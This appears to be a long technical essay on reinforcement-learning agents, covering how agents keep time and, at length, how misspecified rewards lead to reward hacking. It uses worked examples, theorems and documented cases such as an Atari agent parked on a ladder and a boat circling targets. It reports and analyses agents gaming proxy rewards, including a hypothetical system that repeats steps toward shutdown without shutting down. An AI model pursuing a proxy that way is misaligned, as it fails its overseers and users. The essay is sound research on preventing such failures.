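The smallest LSTM, which had only 8 memory units, provides better but still thin evidence of embodied timing. In the version of the multi-timer task that required a check on the exact step, two of its runs mastered four target durations and reached the stage with five, further than the larger LSTMs. It also used fewer distinct action sequences. Pednekar and colleagues suggest that fixed movements may be more reliable than implicit timing when the task demands an exact step, but they call the finding preliminary because it rests on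 two runs. The explanation is plausible, since the agent's position can hold some of the information that would otherwise require a larger memory. Blocking a square on the agent's usual route would test it more directly. If the agent then missed the target step, it had probably been timing by the route.

### Taking movement away

Researchers can also rule out movement as a clock by giving the agent nothing to move. In a video experiment Pednekar and colleagues published in 2025, the agent could only mark a frame or let it pass, and the next frame appeared either way. The agent had no gaze or position to control, so it had to keep track of time using the video or activity inside its network.

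The units with the most influence on the decision to mark a frame had some of the strongest oscillations at the four-frame interval the agent had learned. This is only suggestive, because any network that marks every fourth frame must have some activity that repeats every four frames, however it keeps time. The agent's success with a blank video is more convincing. It also scored 4.35 out of 5 on frames in random order, so it no longer needed cues from the video.

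The finished clock was internal, but the agent could build it only while watching a video in which one frame led naturally to the next. New agents failed when the researchers trained them only on blank frames, on one repeated frame or on random frames.

Movement is harder to rule out in animals. In *A virtual reality time reproduction task for rodents*, Henke, Flanagin and Thurley (2022) had gerbils reproduce the duration of a visual signal by walking along a virtual corridor. The corridor had no prominent landmarks, and the researchers could change how the scene moved relative to the animal's steps, so the gerbils couldn't learn to match each duration to a distance. The rats in *Bidirectional Cerebellar Control of Suprasecond Timing in Rats* had to keep their heads in a port while they waited. They barely moved their bodies, but the researchers didn't measure smaller movements such as whisking,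 which could in principle also mark time.

### Counting on one's fingers

Pednekar and colleagues compare embodied timing to counting or repeated finger tapping. But a cook who counts off 12 seconds on her fingers is surely timing the soup rather than avoiding the task. Her fingers only record how many counts have passed. She has to space the counts evenly herself, and if she hurries, she finishes too soon. By contrast, the belt sets the pace for the rat, and the simulator sets it for an agent in a grid.

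It is often difficult to tell which part of a neural network sets the pace. A more practical approach is to change the conditions and see whether the agent's method still works. Especially informative changes are a new duration, new surroundings, and limits on how the agent may move. The agent should face them without further training, because otherwise it could learn a new routine.

| Method | New duration | New surroundings | Limited movement |
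|---|---|---|---|
| Counting on fingers | Works | Works | Works if the cook can count silently |
| Fixed 12-step walk | Fails | Fails if the route doesn't fit | Fails |
| Rat riding the belt | Less accurate | Less accurate when the belt speed varies | Not tested directly |
| Feedforward agent's gaze path | Works, but less well | Not tested | Not tested |
| LSTM that counts up and down | Works | Not tested | Not tested |
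| LSTM that marks video frames | Not tested | Works on a blank video | Had no movement to limit |

On this test, finger-counting is a way of timing, and the fixed walk is a proxy for timing. The feedforward agent's gaze path falls between the two. It depends on movement, but it is more than a memorized routine because it works for a range of durations and, to some extent, for new ones.

An internal clock can fail the test too. The researchers trained a separate video-marking agent for each interval, and nothing in their results suggests that an agent trained on four frames could switch to five. In *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory*, Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj (2025) found that LSTM agents had trouble learning across a wide range of time scales. They built a memory that represents the past on a logarithmic scale, so doubling every duration shifts the pattern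 of activity without changing its shape. Agents with this memory learned well across the range. For a robot that must time many different durations, this kind of memory may matter more than whether the robot also uses its body to keep time.

How much the other changes matter depends on where the robot will work. On a production line where the belt never changes speed, riding the belt is an easy and accurate way to time a wait, so a designer has little reason to require an internal estimate of elapsed time. In a home, someone will eventually leave a chair in the robot's path. A robot that times the soup by its usual walk will then come back late, even though it was always on time in training.

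## Rewarding a step on the way to the goal

An agent that polls the oven still delivers the soup. The result can be much worse when the reward function also rewards a step on the way to the goal, because the agent may get more reward by stopping at that step than by finishing. Designers add such rewards deliberately in reward shaping, but a reward function learned from human judgements can also contain them unintentionally.

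Marklund and colleagues analyse this failure by distinguishing terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which they want only as a means to something else. In their opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy them, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that sees only her choice can't tell which. If it wrongly concludes that she enjoys vegetables, it will cook more of them, when she would prefer a healthier ice cream.

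Reinforcement learning distinguishes reward from value. The reward of a state is what the agent receives there, and its value is the reward the agent can expect from that point on. For a chess player who cares only about winning, capturing the opponent's queen has high value but no reward. A proxy reward conflates the two if the agent receives it for reaching a state that matters only because of what usually follows.

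### A three-state example

The environment that Marklund and colleagues study has three states. The agent earns 0 in the "common state", −1 at the "instrumental goal" and a large reward, M, at the "terminal goal". At each step it chooses to move or stay. Moving out of the common state succeeds only with a small probability, ε, while moving from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal. The agent can stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal for as long as it likes, but it always returns from the terminal goal to the common state.

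The household robot could face a similar situation. It waits in the hallway until the family leaves the kitchen, gets in the way by standing in the doorway with a mop, and then cleans the floor. Then it has to wait in the hallway again.

Marklund and colleagues judge policies by their average reward per step over an indefinitely long run, instead of by discounted return. Suppose M is 20 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step at each goal, so a full cycle lasts about 102 steps. Its average true reward is

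(20 − 1) / 102 ≈ 0.19

No policy does better. An agent that never leaves the common state earns 0, and one that stays at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Suppose the proxy reward is the same except that it gives 1 at the instrumental goal. An agent that keeps cycling gets an average proxy reward of (20 + 1) / 102, or about 0.21 per step, while one that stays at the instrumental goal gets 1 per step. The best policy under the proxy is to go to the instrumental goal and stay there. This policy gets −1 per step in true reward, which is worse for the owner than having the robot stay in the hallway.

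The terminal goal gives 20 times as much reward per visit, but the agent can spend only about one step in 102 there. It can spend almost every step at the instrumental goal, so a small error in that goal's reward has a much larger effect. In this example, any reward above about 0.2 for the instrumental goal is enough to keep the agent there.

The skipped part of the task is easy to learn and carry out, since a single move from the instrumental goal is certain to complete it. It is hard only because the opportunity rarely arises. More training won't help, because staying at the instrumental goal is the best policy under the proxy.

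The result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying at the instrumental goal has a return of 100, compared with about 41 for cycling, so the agent would not finish the task. With a discount factor below about 0.96, cycling has the higher return and the agent would finish the task, because the reward of 20 is only one step away and later rewards count for less.

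### How much conflation it takes

Marklund and colleagues define conflation with the equation

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

Here r is the true reward, r̂ is the proxy reward and V* is the value of each state under the best policy, measured relative to that policy's average reward so that the total stays finite over an endless run. The degree of conflation, β, is greater than 0 and at most 1. At β = 1, the proxy rewards the agent with the value of each state. The positive constant c rescales the proxy, and the constant k adds the same amount everywhere. Neither changes how the proxy ranks policies.

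Only differences in value matter, so we can set the value of the common state to 0. The terminal goal then has a value of about 19.81, which is its reward of 20 minus the average of 0.19 that the best policy earns per step. The instrumental goal comes one step earlier and has a reward of -1, so its value is about 18.63. It has the lowest true reward of the three, but its value is almost as high as the terminal goal's.

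Mixing even a little of this value into the reward changes the payment at the instrumental goal considerably:

| Degree of conflation (β) | Proxy reward at instrumental goal | Proxy reward at terminal goal | Average proxy reward for cycling | Average proxy reward for staying at instrumental goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true reward) | −1.00 | 20.00 | 0.19 | −1.00 |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | 19.99 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
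| 0.10 | 0.96 | 19.98 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| 1 (value only) | 18.63 | 19.81 | 0.38 | 18.63 |

Staying becomes the best policy at a β of about 0.06. When M is large and ε is small, the threshold is roughly 1/M + ε. A β of about 1/M offsets the true penalty of 1 at the instrumental goal, and about another ε makes staying there yield more reward than cycling. The threshold therefore falls as the goal becomes more valuable or harder to revisit. With M at 1,000 and ε at 0.001, conflation of 0.2 per cent is enough.

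Theorem 1 states that in this environment, for any fixed minimum degree of conflation β, however small, the best policy under the proxy earns −1 in true reward if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof uses an ε below β/3 and an M above 9/β², which are stricter limits than necessary. For conflation of 10 per cent, they require M to exceed 900, although 20 is enough in the table. Slight conflation is not disastrous in every version of the environment, since conflation of 5 per cent leaves the best policy unchanged when M is 20 and ε is 0.01.

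The example meets both of Marklund and colleagues' conditions for this sensitivity. The goal is hard to revisit, while the intermediate state, whose true reward is well below average, is easy to revisit. Changing either condition removes the problem. If moving out of the common state always succeeded, a cycle would take three steps and earn a proxy reward of 7 per step, far more than the 1 for staying. If the agent couldn't stay at the instrumental goal, it would have to go on to the terminal goal, and the extra reward would do no harm.

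Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 applies only to their three-state environment and leave a more general theorem to future work. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings, since a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of true reward and value. The strict definition matters little in their example, where a reward above 0.2 in one state is enough to cause the failure. It is less clear how often real tasks combine a goal that is hard to revisit with an intermediate state where the agent can linger.

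### How human choices can produce conflation

A designer who adds a payment for an intermediate step at least knows that it is there. But designers often learn a reward from people's choices instead of writing one. They show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, ask which they prefer, and fit a reward function to the answers. The usual method assumes that the choice depends only on the reward earned within each clip:

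P(A chosen over B) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

R is the total reward in a clip, and σ is the logistic function, which converts a difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50 per cent, and a large positive difference gives nearly 100 per cent.

People also think about what will happen after a clip ends. Someone comparing two clips from chess games, for example, would consider who is likely to win from each final position. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) therefore models people's choices using the "bootstrapped return", which is the reward within the clip plus the estimated value of its last state.

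Theorem 2 covers the case where people choose in this way but the learning method assumes they consider only reward. It requires that each pair of clips show two different steps from the same starting state, and that the comparisons link all the states, directly or through a chain. With unlimited data, the learned reward then equals V* plus a constant, which is complete conflation.

Both clips begin in the same state, so the reward there cancels out and the person's choice depends only on the difference in value between the two end states. The learning method treats that difference as a difference in reward. Each difference gives a different choice probability, so the method can match the person's choices only if the differences in reward equal the differences in value.

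In the worked example, a person would almost always prefer reaching the instrumental goal to staying in the common state, because the difference in value is 18.63. They would prefer moving on to the terminal goal to staying at the instrumental goal about 77 per cent of the time, because that difference is only 1.19. Both preferences are sensible, and the person favours finishing the task. But the learned reward is 18.63 higher at the instrumental goal than in the common state, and the agent can collect that extra reward at every step by staying there.

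By Theorem 3, this leads to the worst possible policy for any ε between 0 and 1 if M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). When ε is 0.01, M only has to exceed about 1.01. A learned reward can therefore trap the agent even when the goal is worth barely more than the cost of reaching it.

Theorems 2 and 3 cover only single-step clips. In longer clips, the reward earned along the way influences people's choices more, so the learned reward becomes a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment here too, but the theorems don't prove it, and the outcome would depend on how much value remained in the mixture. Theorem 3 also assumes that people judge the value of each state correctly.

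Marklund and Van Roy propose fitting a reward function and a value function to people's choices at the same time. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly and wrongly believes that if it leaves the left side of a grid, it will reappear on the right. The person may prefer a clip in which the robot heads left. A method that assumes the person understands the grid would infer a large reward on the left. With both functions, the preference can be explained by the person's expectations, so the reward can still reflect only the wish to reach the treasure quickly. In simulations, this method recovered the reward even when people's beliefs were wrong. Marklund and colleagues doubt that any method can separate reward from value perfectly, and in their environment a small remaining error could be enough to trap the agent.

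They also describe how the problem might arise in an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients in exposure therapy practise resisting a compulsion, perhaps for a minute at first and then for longer. A reward function learned from choices between therapy transcripts would probably reward each short success. Cured patients leave, which ends the rewards, so the policy with the highest proxy reward might have patients repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely. A responsible provider would correct this once it became obvious, but Marklund and colleagues point out that the system might then end up pursuing another intermediate goal.

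In another hypothetical case, a user wants a system to shut down. If the learned reward function credits steps towards shutdown, the system can get more reward by repeating those steps than by shutting down.

### Stuck on the ladder

The closest documented cases come from Atari games. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games, using rewards from a neural network, called a reward model, instead of the game scores. They trained the reward model on comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds.

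In the main experiments, new comparisons arrived throughout training, so they could correct a reward model that an agent had begun to exploit. Ibarz and colleagues also froze finished reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the new agents did much worse than those in the main experiments. Their predicted reward rose while their actual scores fell. The researchers found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models.

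In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must use a ladder to reach a key. Marklund and colleagues describe a video from these experiments in which the agent climbs to the top rung and stays there. The reward model gave higher rewards as the agent moved up the ladder, although climbing was only a step towards the key.

This case meets both conditions. The agent could stay on the top rung indefinitely, but it couldn't keep collecting the reward for finishing the level. Marklund and colleagues consider the goal impossible to revisit because the game ends after the level. However, Ibarz and colleagues hid the end of each game from the agent and joined successive games, so it could presumably reach the goal again after a restart. That makes the case even more like the three-state example, in which the agent returns to the common state and has to wait for another chance.

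It is less clear that human expectations caused the error, which is the explanation Theorem 2 would suggest. The frozen reward models appear to have come from preferences simulated by a program, which compared the game scores of the two clips and had no expectations about what would happen next. Ibarz and colleagues instead attribute the exploitation to imprecisely timed rewards. If a clip includes both the climb and the key, for example, the comparison doesn't show which moment earned the points, so the model may assign some of the reward to the climb. The ladder is good evidence of what an agent does when it is rewarded for a step toward the goal, but weak evidence that people's choices produce such rewards.

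The experiments with human judges are more relevant to that claim. Ibarz and colleagues asked contractors to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but the contractors favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This created "reward pits" that trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the contractors gave hitting the ball, which is a means of scoring, priority over scoring itself. An agent could therefore sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. This is close to the process behind Theorem 2, although the researchers did not measure a degree of conflation.

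*Private Eye* fits only partly. The agent paced left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and collected reward from the model without catching him. This resembles staying on the ladder. But the agent also sometimes jumped towards the suspect and missed, which suggests that the model rewarded near misses too. Marklund and colleagues treat rewarding near misses as a separate problem from conflation. A near miss may look so much like a catch that the model can't easily distinguish them.

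### Boats, bicycles and blocks

A boat-racing agent also earned a high score without completing its task, but its reward doesn't fit the definition of conflation. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on *CoastRunners*, a game in which players race round a course and score points by hitting targets along the way. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

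The targets were supposed to indicate progress, but hitting the same three again did not bring the boat any closer to the finish. A reward that combined true reward with value would have rewarded getting closer. The game instead rewarded hitting targets and did not directly reward progress round the course. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) attributes the circling to badly designed reward shaping, which can change the best policy unless it is potential-based, a restricted form that preserves the ranking of policies.

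A 1998 case, which Marklund and colleagues also cite, is more like the three-state example. Researchers rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to a goal, and it learned to circle the goal without reaching it. Being near the goal has value, unlike hitting the same target again.

Some agents repeat an easy action even when it isn't the best way to earn the proxy reward. Pan and colleagues cite agents in *Elevator Action*, *Kangaroo* and *Bank Heist* that settled into suboptimal loops that repeatedly earned a small reward. If another policy would have scored higher in the game, the problem lay at least partly in the learning. Theorem 1 instead concerns an agent that has found the best policy under a faulty reward.

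The block-flipping robot fits the theorem less well than any of these cases. Krakovna and colleagues describe a task in which a simulated robot arm had to put a red block on top of a blue one. The designers measured the wrong thing, rewarding the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block over. An upside-down block is no closer to being stacked, so flipping it has no special value as a step towards the goal.

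*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) reports that an agent kept hold of a brick instead of stacking it, because the reward for grasping would stop before the reward for stacking began. Holding the brick was a step towards the goal, but the agent could keep collecting reward for it without stacking the brick.

But this case doesn't meet the condition that the goal be hard to revisit, at least with the published reward values. The agent earned 0.25 per step for holding the brick and 1 per step while the bricks were stacked. Suppose it grasped the brick at step 50 of a 150-step episode. Holding it until the end would earn about 25, while stacking it at step 80 would bring the total to about 78. Stacking was the better policy, but an agent that had not yet learned to stack would lose the grasping reward whenever it let go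 of the brick and failed to stack it.

Popov and colleagues largely overcame this by rewarding more of the intermediate steps. When they rewarded only the finished stack, agents that started with both bricks on the table never learned the task. With added rewards for reaching and grasping, the agents learned only to hold the brick. They learned to stack it once the researchers also rewarded them for carrying it towards the other brick. The agents were less likely to get stuck on an intermediate step because the finished stack earned more reward at every time step for as long as it stood.

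## Rewards that omit or underweight part of the task

The agent on the ladder received too much reward for a step towards the goal. A reward function can also give too little reward for part of the task, or none at all. Because the agent has limited time and energy, working on that part leaves less of both for everything else that earns reward. Several formal models describe how agents respond, but they differ in whether they predict that an agent will avoid hard subtasks in particular or only under-rewarded ones.

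### Two tasks competing for effort

Economists studied this problem in human workers first. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking and concentrate on the basic skills that standardized tests measure. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares employment contracts with reward functions, because writing either one requires turning a goal into something that can be put into practice.

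In the model, the worker chooses how much effort to spend on each task, earns more for better measured performance, and bears a personal cost of effort. In a simple case with two tasks, the worker spends efforts e₁ and e₂, earns a₁ and a₂ per unit of effort, and ends up with

a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ − (e₁ + e₂)²/2

The cost depends only on total effort, so moving a unit of effort from task 2 to task 1 doesn't change it. If a₁ is larger than a₂, the move adds a₁ − a₂ to the worker's pay, so the worker puts all effort into task 1 and e₂ is 0. The worker then maximizes a₁e₁ − e₁²/2 by setting e₁ equal to a₁.

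With a₁ at 1 and a₂ at 0.9, the worker spends 1 unit of effort on task 1 and none on task 2, for a payoff of 0.5. Splitting the same effort equally would give 0.45. A 10 per cent difference in pay is enough to remove all effort from task 2, and raising a₂ to 1.1 would move all the effort there. If the two tasks paid the same, the worker would have no reason to prefer any split.

Few pairs of tasks are perfectly interchangeable. A more general cost is

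(e₁² + e₂²)/2 + k·e₁e₂

where k measures how effort on one task affects the cost of adding effort to the other. With k at 1, this is the same cost as before. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) gives the standard terms. Tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other more costly, and complements if it makes it less costly. When both tasks receive some effort and k is between −1 and 1, the worker's best choice for task 2 is

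e₂ = (a₂ − k·a₁)/(1 − k²)

If a₂ is less than k·a₁, task 2 gets nothing. The table shows the effort on task 2 when task 1 pays 1:

| k | Relationship between the tasks | Effort if task 2 pays 0.9 | Effort if task 2 pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interchangeable | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Partial substitutes | 0.53 | 0 |
| 0 | Independent | 0.90 | 0 |
| −0.5 | Complements | 1.87 | 0.67 |

An agent will completely neglect a slightly under-rewarded task only if it is a very close substitute for the better-rewarded one. If the tasks are complements, meaning that work on one makes the other easier, the agent can put effort into a task that earns no reward. For example, a robot that has filled a bucket to mop the hallway has already done some of the work of mopping the kitchen.

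Holmstrom and Milgrom study tasks that are hard to measure, but such tasks may be easy to do. To include difficulty, suppose that the tasks are interchangeable again, but the worker is paid for results and each result on task 2 takes d units of effort. The worker then earns a₂/d per unit of effort on task 2. If d is 2, task 2 has to pay more than twice as much per result as task 1 to receive any effort. The model therefore predicts that agents will avoid tasks that pay badly for the effort they take. A hard task is at risk whenever its reward doesn't rise with its difficulty, even if it pays more per result than an easier one.

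Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy, a fixed wage, is unlikely to help a designer of learning agents. In their example, a homeowner can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. Any bonus for punctuality would draw all the contractor's attention away from the unmeasured qualities. If the job is worthless without those qualities, the best contract pays a fixed wage. The fixed wage works because the model assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and will follow the employer's wishes when they have no preference. A reinforcement learning agent with a constant reward has nothing to learn from, and if two policies earn the same reward, it may settle on either.

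### When a hard task gets no effort at all

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, but the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent's behaviour reflects a mixture of the evaluation and the designer's real priorities, and a parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets the evaluation's influence. If the evaluation misses a dimension, the agent gives that dimension only 1 − λ times the weight the designer would.

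Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into these missed dimensions than the designer would choose. Whether it puts in less or none depends partly on difficulty. Each dimension has its own production function, which converts effort into quality with diminishing returns. If the first bit of effort is extremely productive in every dimension, the agent puts some effort into each. Otherwise, it may abandon a dimension completely.

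A hypothetical example shows why difficulty matters. An agent has 1 unit of effort to divide between accuracy, which the evaluation misses, and formatting, which it covers. The designer values accuracy at 2 and formatting at 1. With λ at 0.5 and an evaluation that weights formatting at 1, the agent gives accuracy and formatting equal weight. Effort e produces quality ln(1 + e/d), where a larger d means early effort achieves less. For formatting, d is 1.

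| Difficulty of accuracy | Effort the designer would choose for accuracy | Effort the agent spends on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (d = 1) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hard (d = 3) | 0.33 | 0 |

The agent underweights accuracy by the same amount in both rows, but it halves its effort on accuracy when accuracy is easy and spends none when accuracy is hard. With these production functions, the model predicts that the agent avoids hard subtasks in particular. However, a bad reward isn't always the reason an agent gives up on a hard subtask. A designer who valued accuracy and formatting equally would also want the agent to spend no effort on accuracy when it is hard.

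Wang and Huang also propose a distortion index, the agent's weight for a dimension divided by the designer's, to predict which dimensions will suffer. They claim that a higher index means more effort when the production functions are the same. The easy case in the table is a counterexample, because the agent spends the same effort on formatting and accuracy even though the index is 1 for formatting and 0.5 for accuracy. The proof assumes that the designer's weights are equal, a condition missing from the formal statement. Wang and Huang acknowledge that different production functions can change the ranking, so a designer looking only at reward weights could overlook the hard dimensions.

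They also argue that the problem grows as agents gain more tools, because pairs of tools can interact and each interaction adds something to evaluate. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions of quality and 100 tools give at least 5,050. Unless spending on evaluation keeps pace, the share of dimensions it covers approaches zero. But this counts dimensions without considering their importance or difficulty, so it doesn't show that agents with more tools will skip more of the work that matters.

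### Attributes the reward leaves out

A designer may leave something out of the reward altogether. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy reward depends on only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but all the attributes draw on a shared resource, which limits how much the robot can provide. Each attribute also has a minimum. The robot gradually changes the world to raise its proxy reward as far as the resource allows.

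Theorem 1 of "Consequences of Misaligned AI" states that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy reward ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could raise the proxy reward by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resource to increase a rewarded one, so the state couldn't have been final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and they value the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the sum of the squares of the four attributes can't exceed 100. The proxy reward includes only revenue and engagement quality.

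Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0, and that the system starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 18. (The starting values and the minimum are illustrative.) The highest possible total is 20, with all four attributes at 5. Maximizing the proxy reward instead gives about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and 0 each for diversity and well-being. That total is about 14.1, below the starting 18, so the designers end up worse off than when the system started.

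Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. These conditions are common when each additional unit of an attribute is worth less to the person, or uses more of the resource, than the last.

The shared resource gives the robot a reason to reduce what its reward omits. If each attribute had its own supply, the system could raise revenue without gaining anything from lower diversity. Similarly, a household robot with time to spare has no incentive to clean a kitchen its reward omits, but it also gains nothing by making the kitchen dirtier. If cleaning the kitchen takes time the robot could spend earning reward in the attic, it has a reason to stop cleaning a kitchen it used to clean.

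Under Theorem 1, the robot reduces every attribute the reward omits to its minimum, whether the attribute is easy or hard, although neglecting an attribute that uses a lot of the resource frees more of it. Difficulty has more influence on which attributes the designer omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value a person gains from it per unit of the resource. They show that if the proxy reward covers the most sensitive attributes, small increases in that reward also benefit the person, provided that the robot doesn't waste the resource.

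That rule can exclude a hard subtask. A subtask worth 3 that takes 6 units of the resource has a sensitivity of 0.5, while one worth 1 that takes 1 unit has a sensitivity of 1. A designer who could reward only one of them would choose the easier one. That choice is sensible at first, but the robot will eventually neglect the hard subtask. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore suggest that the designer revise the proxy reward regularly as the sensitivities change.

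The theorem covers only omission, and even a small reward can make a difference. If the recommender also earned 0.1 per unit of diversity and well-being, its best policy would keep each at about 0.7 instead of 0, for a total of 15.5. The first units of these attributes use very little of the resource, so even a small reward makes them worth providing. By contrast, if tasks were interchangeable, a worker would ignore one that paid 0.9 times as much as the alternative.

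### When the two rewards disagree about a pair of policies

A designer might hope to find a simplified reward that is always safe to optimise. Skalse and colleagues ask when such a reward exists. In symbols, two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards.

In one version of their room-cleaning example, the attic is worth 1 to the owner, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, but the proxy reward gives 1 for each. Cleaning the attic and bedroom earns 2 under the proxy and is worth 2.5 to the owner, while cleaning only the kitchen earns 1 and is worth 3. The two rewards rank these options in opposite orders, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the kitchen were worth only 2 to the owner, both rewards would rank cleaning the attic and bedroom higher.

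Even with the kitchen worth 3, the best policy under the proxy reward is to clean all three rooms, which is what the owner wants. The difference between the proxy and true rewards matters only if something stops the robot from cleaning every room. Suppose its battery lasts 60 minutes, and the attic and bedroom take 30 minutes each. If the kitchen takes 60 minutes, the robot can clean either the kitchen or the other two rooms, and the proxy reward leads it to skip the kitchen. If the kitchen takes only 30 minutes, the robot can clean any two rooms for the same proxy reward of 2, so it has no incentive to skip the kitchen. Difficulty can therefore determine which policies are available, although it isn't part of the definition of hackability.

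The results depend heavily on which policies the agent can use. Skalse and colleagues prove that if it can use any stochastic policy, meaning one that assigns probabilities to actions, two rewards are unhackable only in trivial cases, where they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

The reward that omits the kitchen, but otherwise matches the owner's value of 1 per room, shows why. It was unhackable because the robot either cleaned a room or didn't, but it becomes hackable if the robot can clean rooms with some probability. A policy that cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, has an expected return of 0.6 under both rewards. A policy that cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen has a lower proxy return, 0.5, but a higher true return, 1.5. The theorem also applies to sets of nearly optimal or nearly deterministic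 policies, so limiting the comparison to them doesn't avoid the problem.

Finite sets of policies are an exception. Skalse and colleagues state that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for such a set, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that the policies' visit counts must also not all lie on a single line. A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. If they all lie on a line, a reward can rank the policies only in one order, in the reverse order, or all equally, so no useful proxy can simplify the ranking without reversing it. This correction affects only unusual cases. The paper also extends the theory to agents that plan with an imperfect model of their environment. It finds that similar disagreements are essentially unavoidable for these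 agents when the set of policies is large, and that the conditions that protect finite sets from reward hacking aren't enough.

These results describe what could go wrong. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that hackability doesn't indicate whether an agent's final policy will be good, bad or catastrophic. Skalse and colleagues accept much of this, and suggest weighting disagreements between the proxy and true rewards by how likely training is to encounter the policies involved. This would account for difficulty, because an agent rarely encounters a policy that is hard to learn. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under a repaired proxy reward, and shows that the repaired reward is unhackable for that pair. This guarantee is much weaker, but it covers the policy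 that optimising the repaired reward is meant to produce.

### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain geometrically why optimising a proxy reward can help at first and then do harm. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. The points for all policies form a solid shape with flat sides, whose corners are deterministic policies. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies in that direction.

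The policy starts inside the shape and moves in the direction of the proxy reward. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward, the true return also rises. When the policy reaches a side of the shape, it can't go any further in the same direction. It then moves along the side in whatever direction still increases the proxy return, which may reduce the true return.

In a simplified example, a robot has 10 hours to clean a building with plenty of bedrooms and kitchens. A bedroom takes 1 hour and a kitchen takes 2. The owner values a bedroom at 1 and a kitchen at 3, but the proxy reward gives 1 for either. The angle between the two rewards is about 27 degrees. The robot begins by cleaning nothing and then cleans more of both kinds of room at the same rate, because they earn the same proxy reward. When it runs out of time, it can increase its proxy reward only by giving up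 a kitchen to clean two more bedrooms. Each swap adds 1 to the proxy reward and takes 1 from the true reward.

| Point in training | Bedrooms | Kitchens | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot runs out of time | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| Best policy under the proxy | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If a kitchen took only half an hour, the same rewards would cause no decline in the true reward. Once the robot ran out of time, it would clean more kitchens and fewer bedrooms, and the true reward would rise from 26.7 to 60. If a kitchen took more than 3 hours, even the owner would prefer the robot to clean bedrooms. The true reward falls only when a kitchen takes between 1 and 3 hours, because the proxy reward for a kitchen is then too small to justify the time, while the true reward is still large enough. Difficulty therefore matters because it determines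 which combinations of rooms the robot can clean, even though neither reward includes it.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often such a decline occurs in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended them to produce proxies at different angles from the true reward. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, so the effect is not rare. But that rate may not apply to rewards that people write, whose errors are unlikely to be random.

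They also derive a rule for stopping before the true return can fall. The designer needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and true rewards. Training should stop when the gain in proxy return, divided by the distance the policy has moved, falls below

sin(θ) × (size of the proxy reward)

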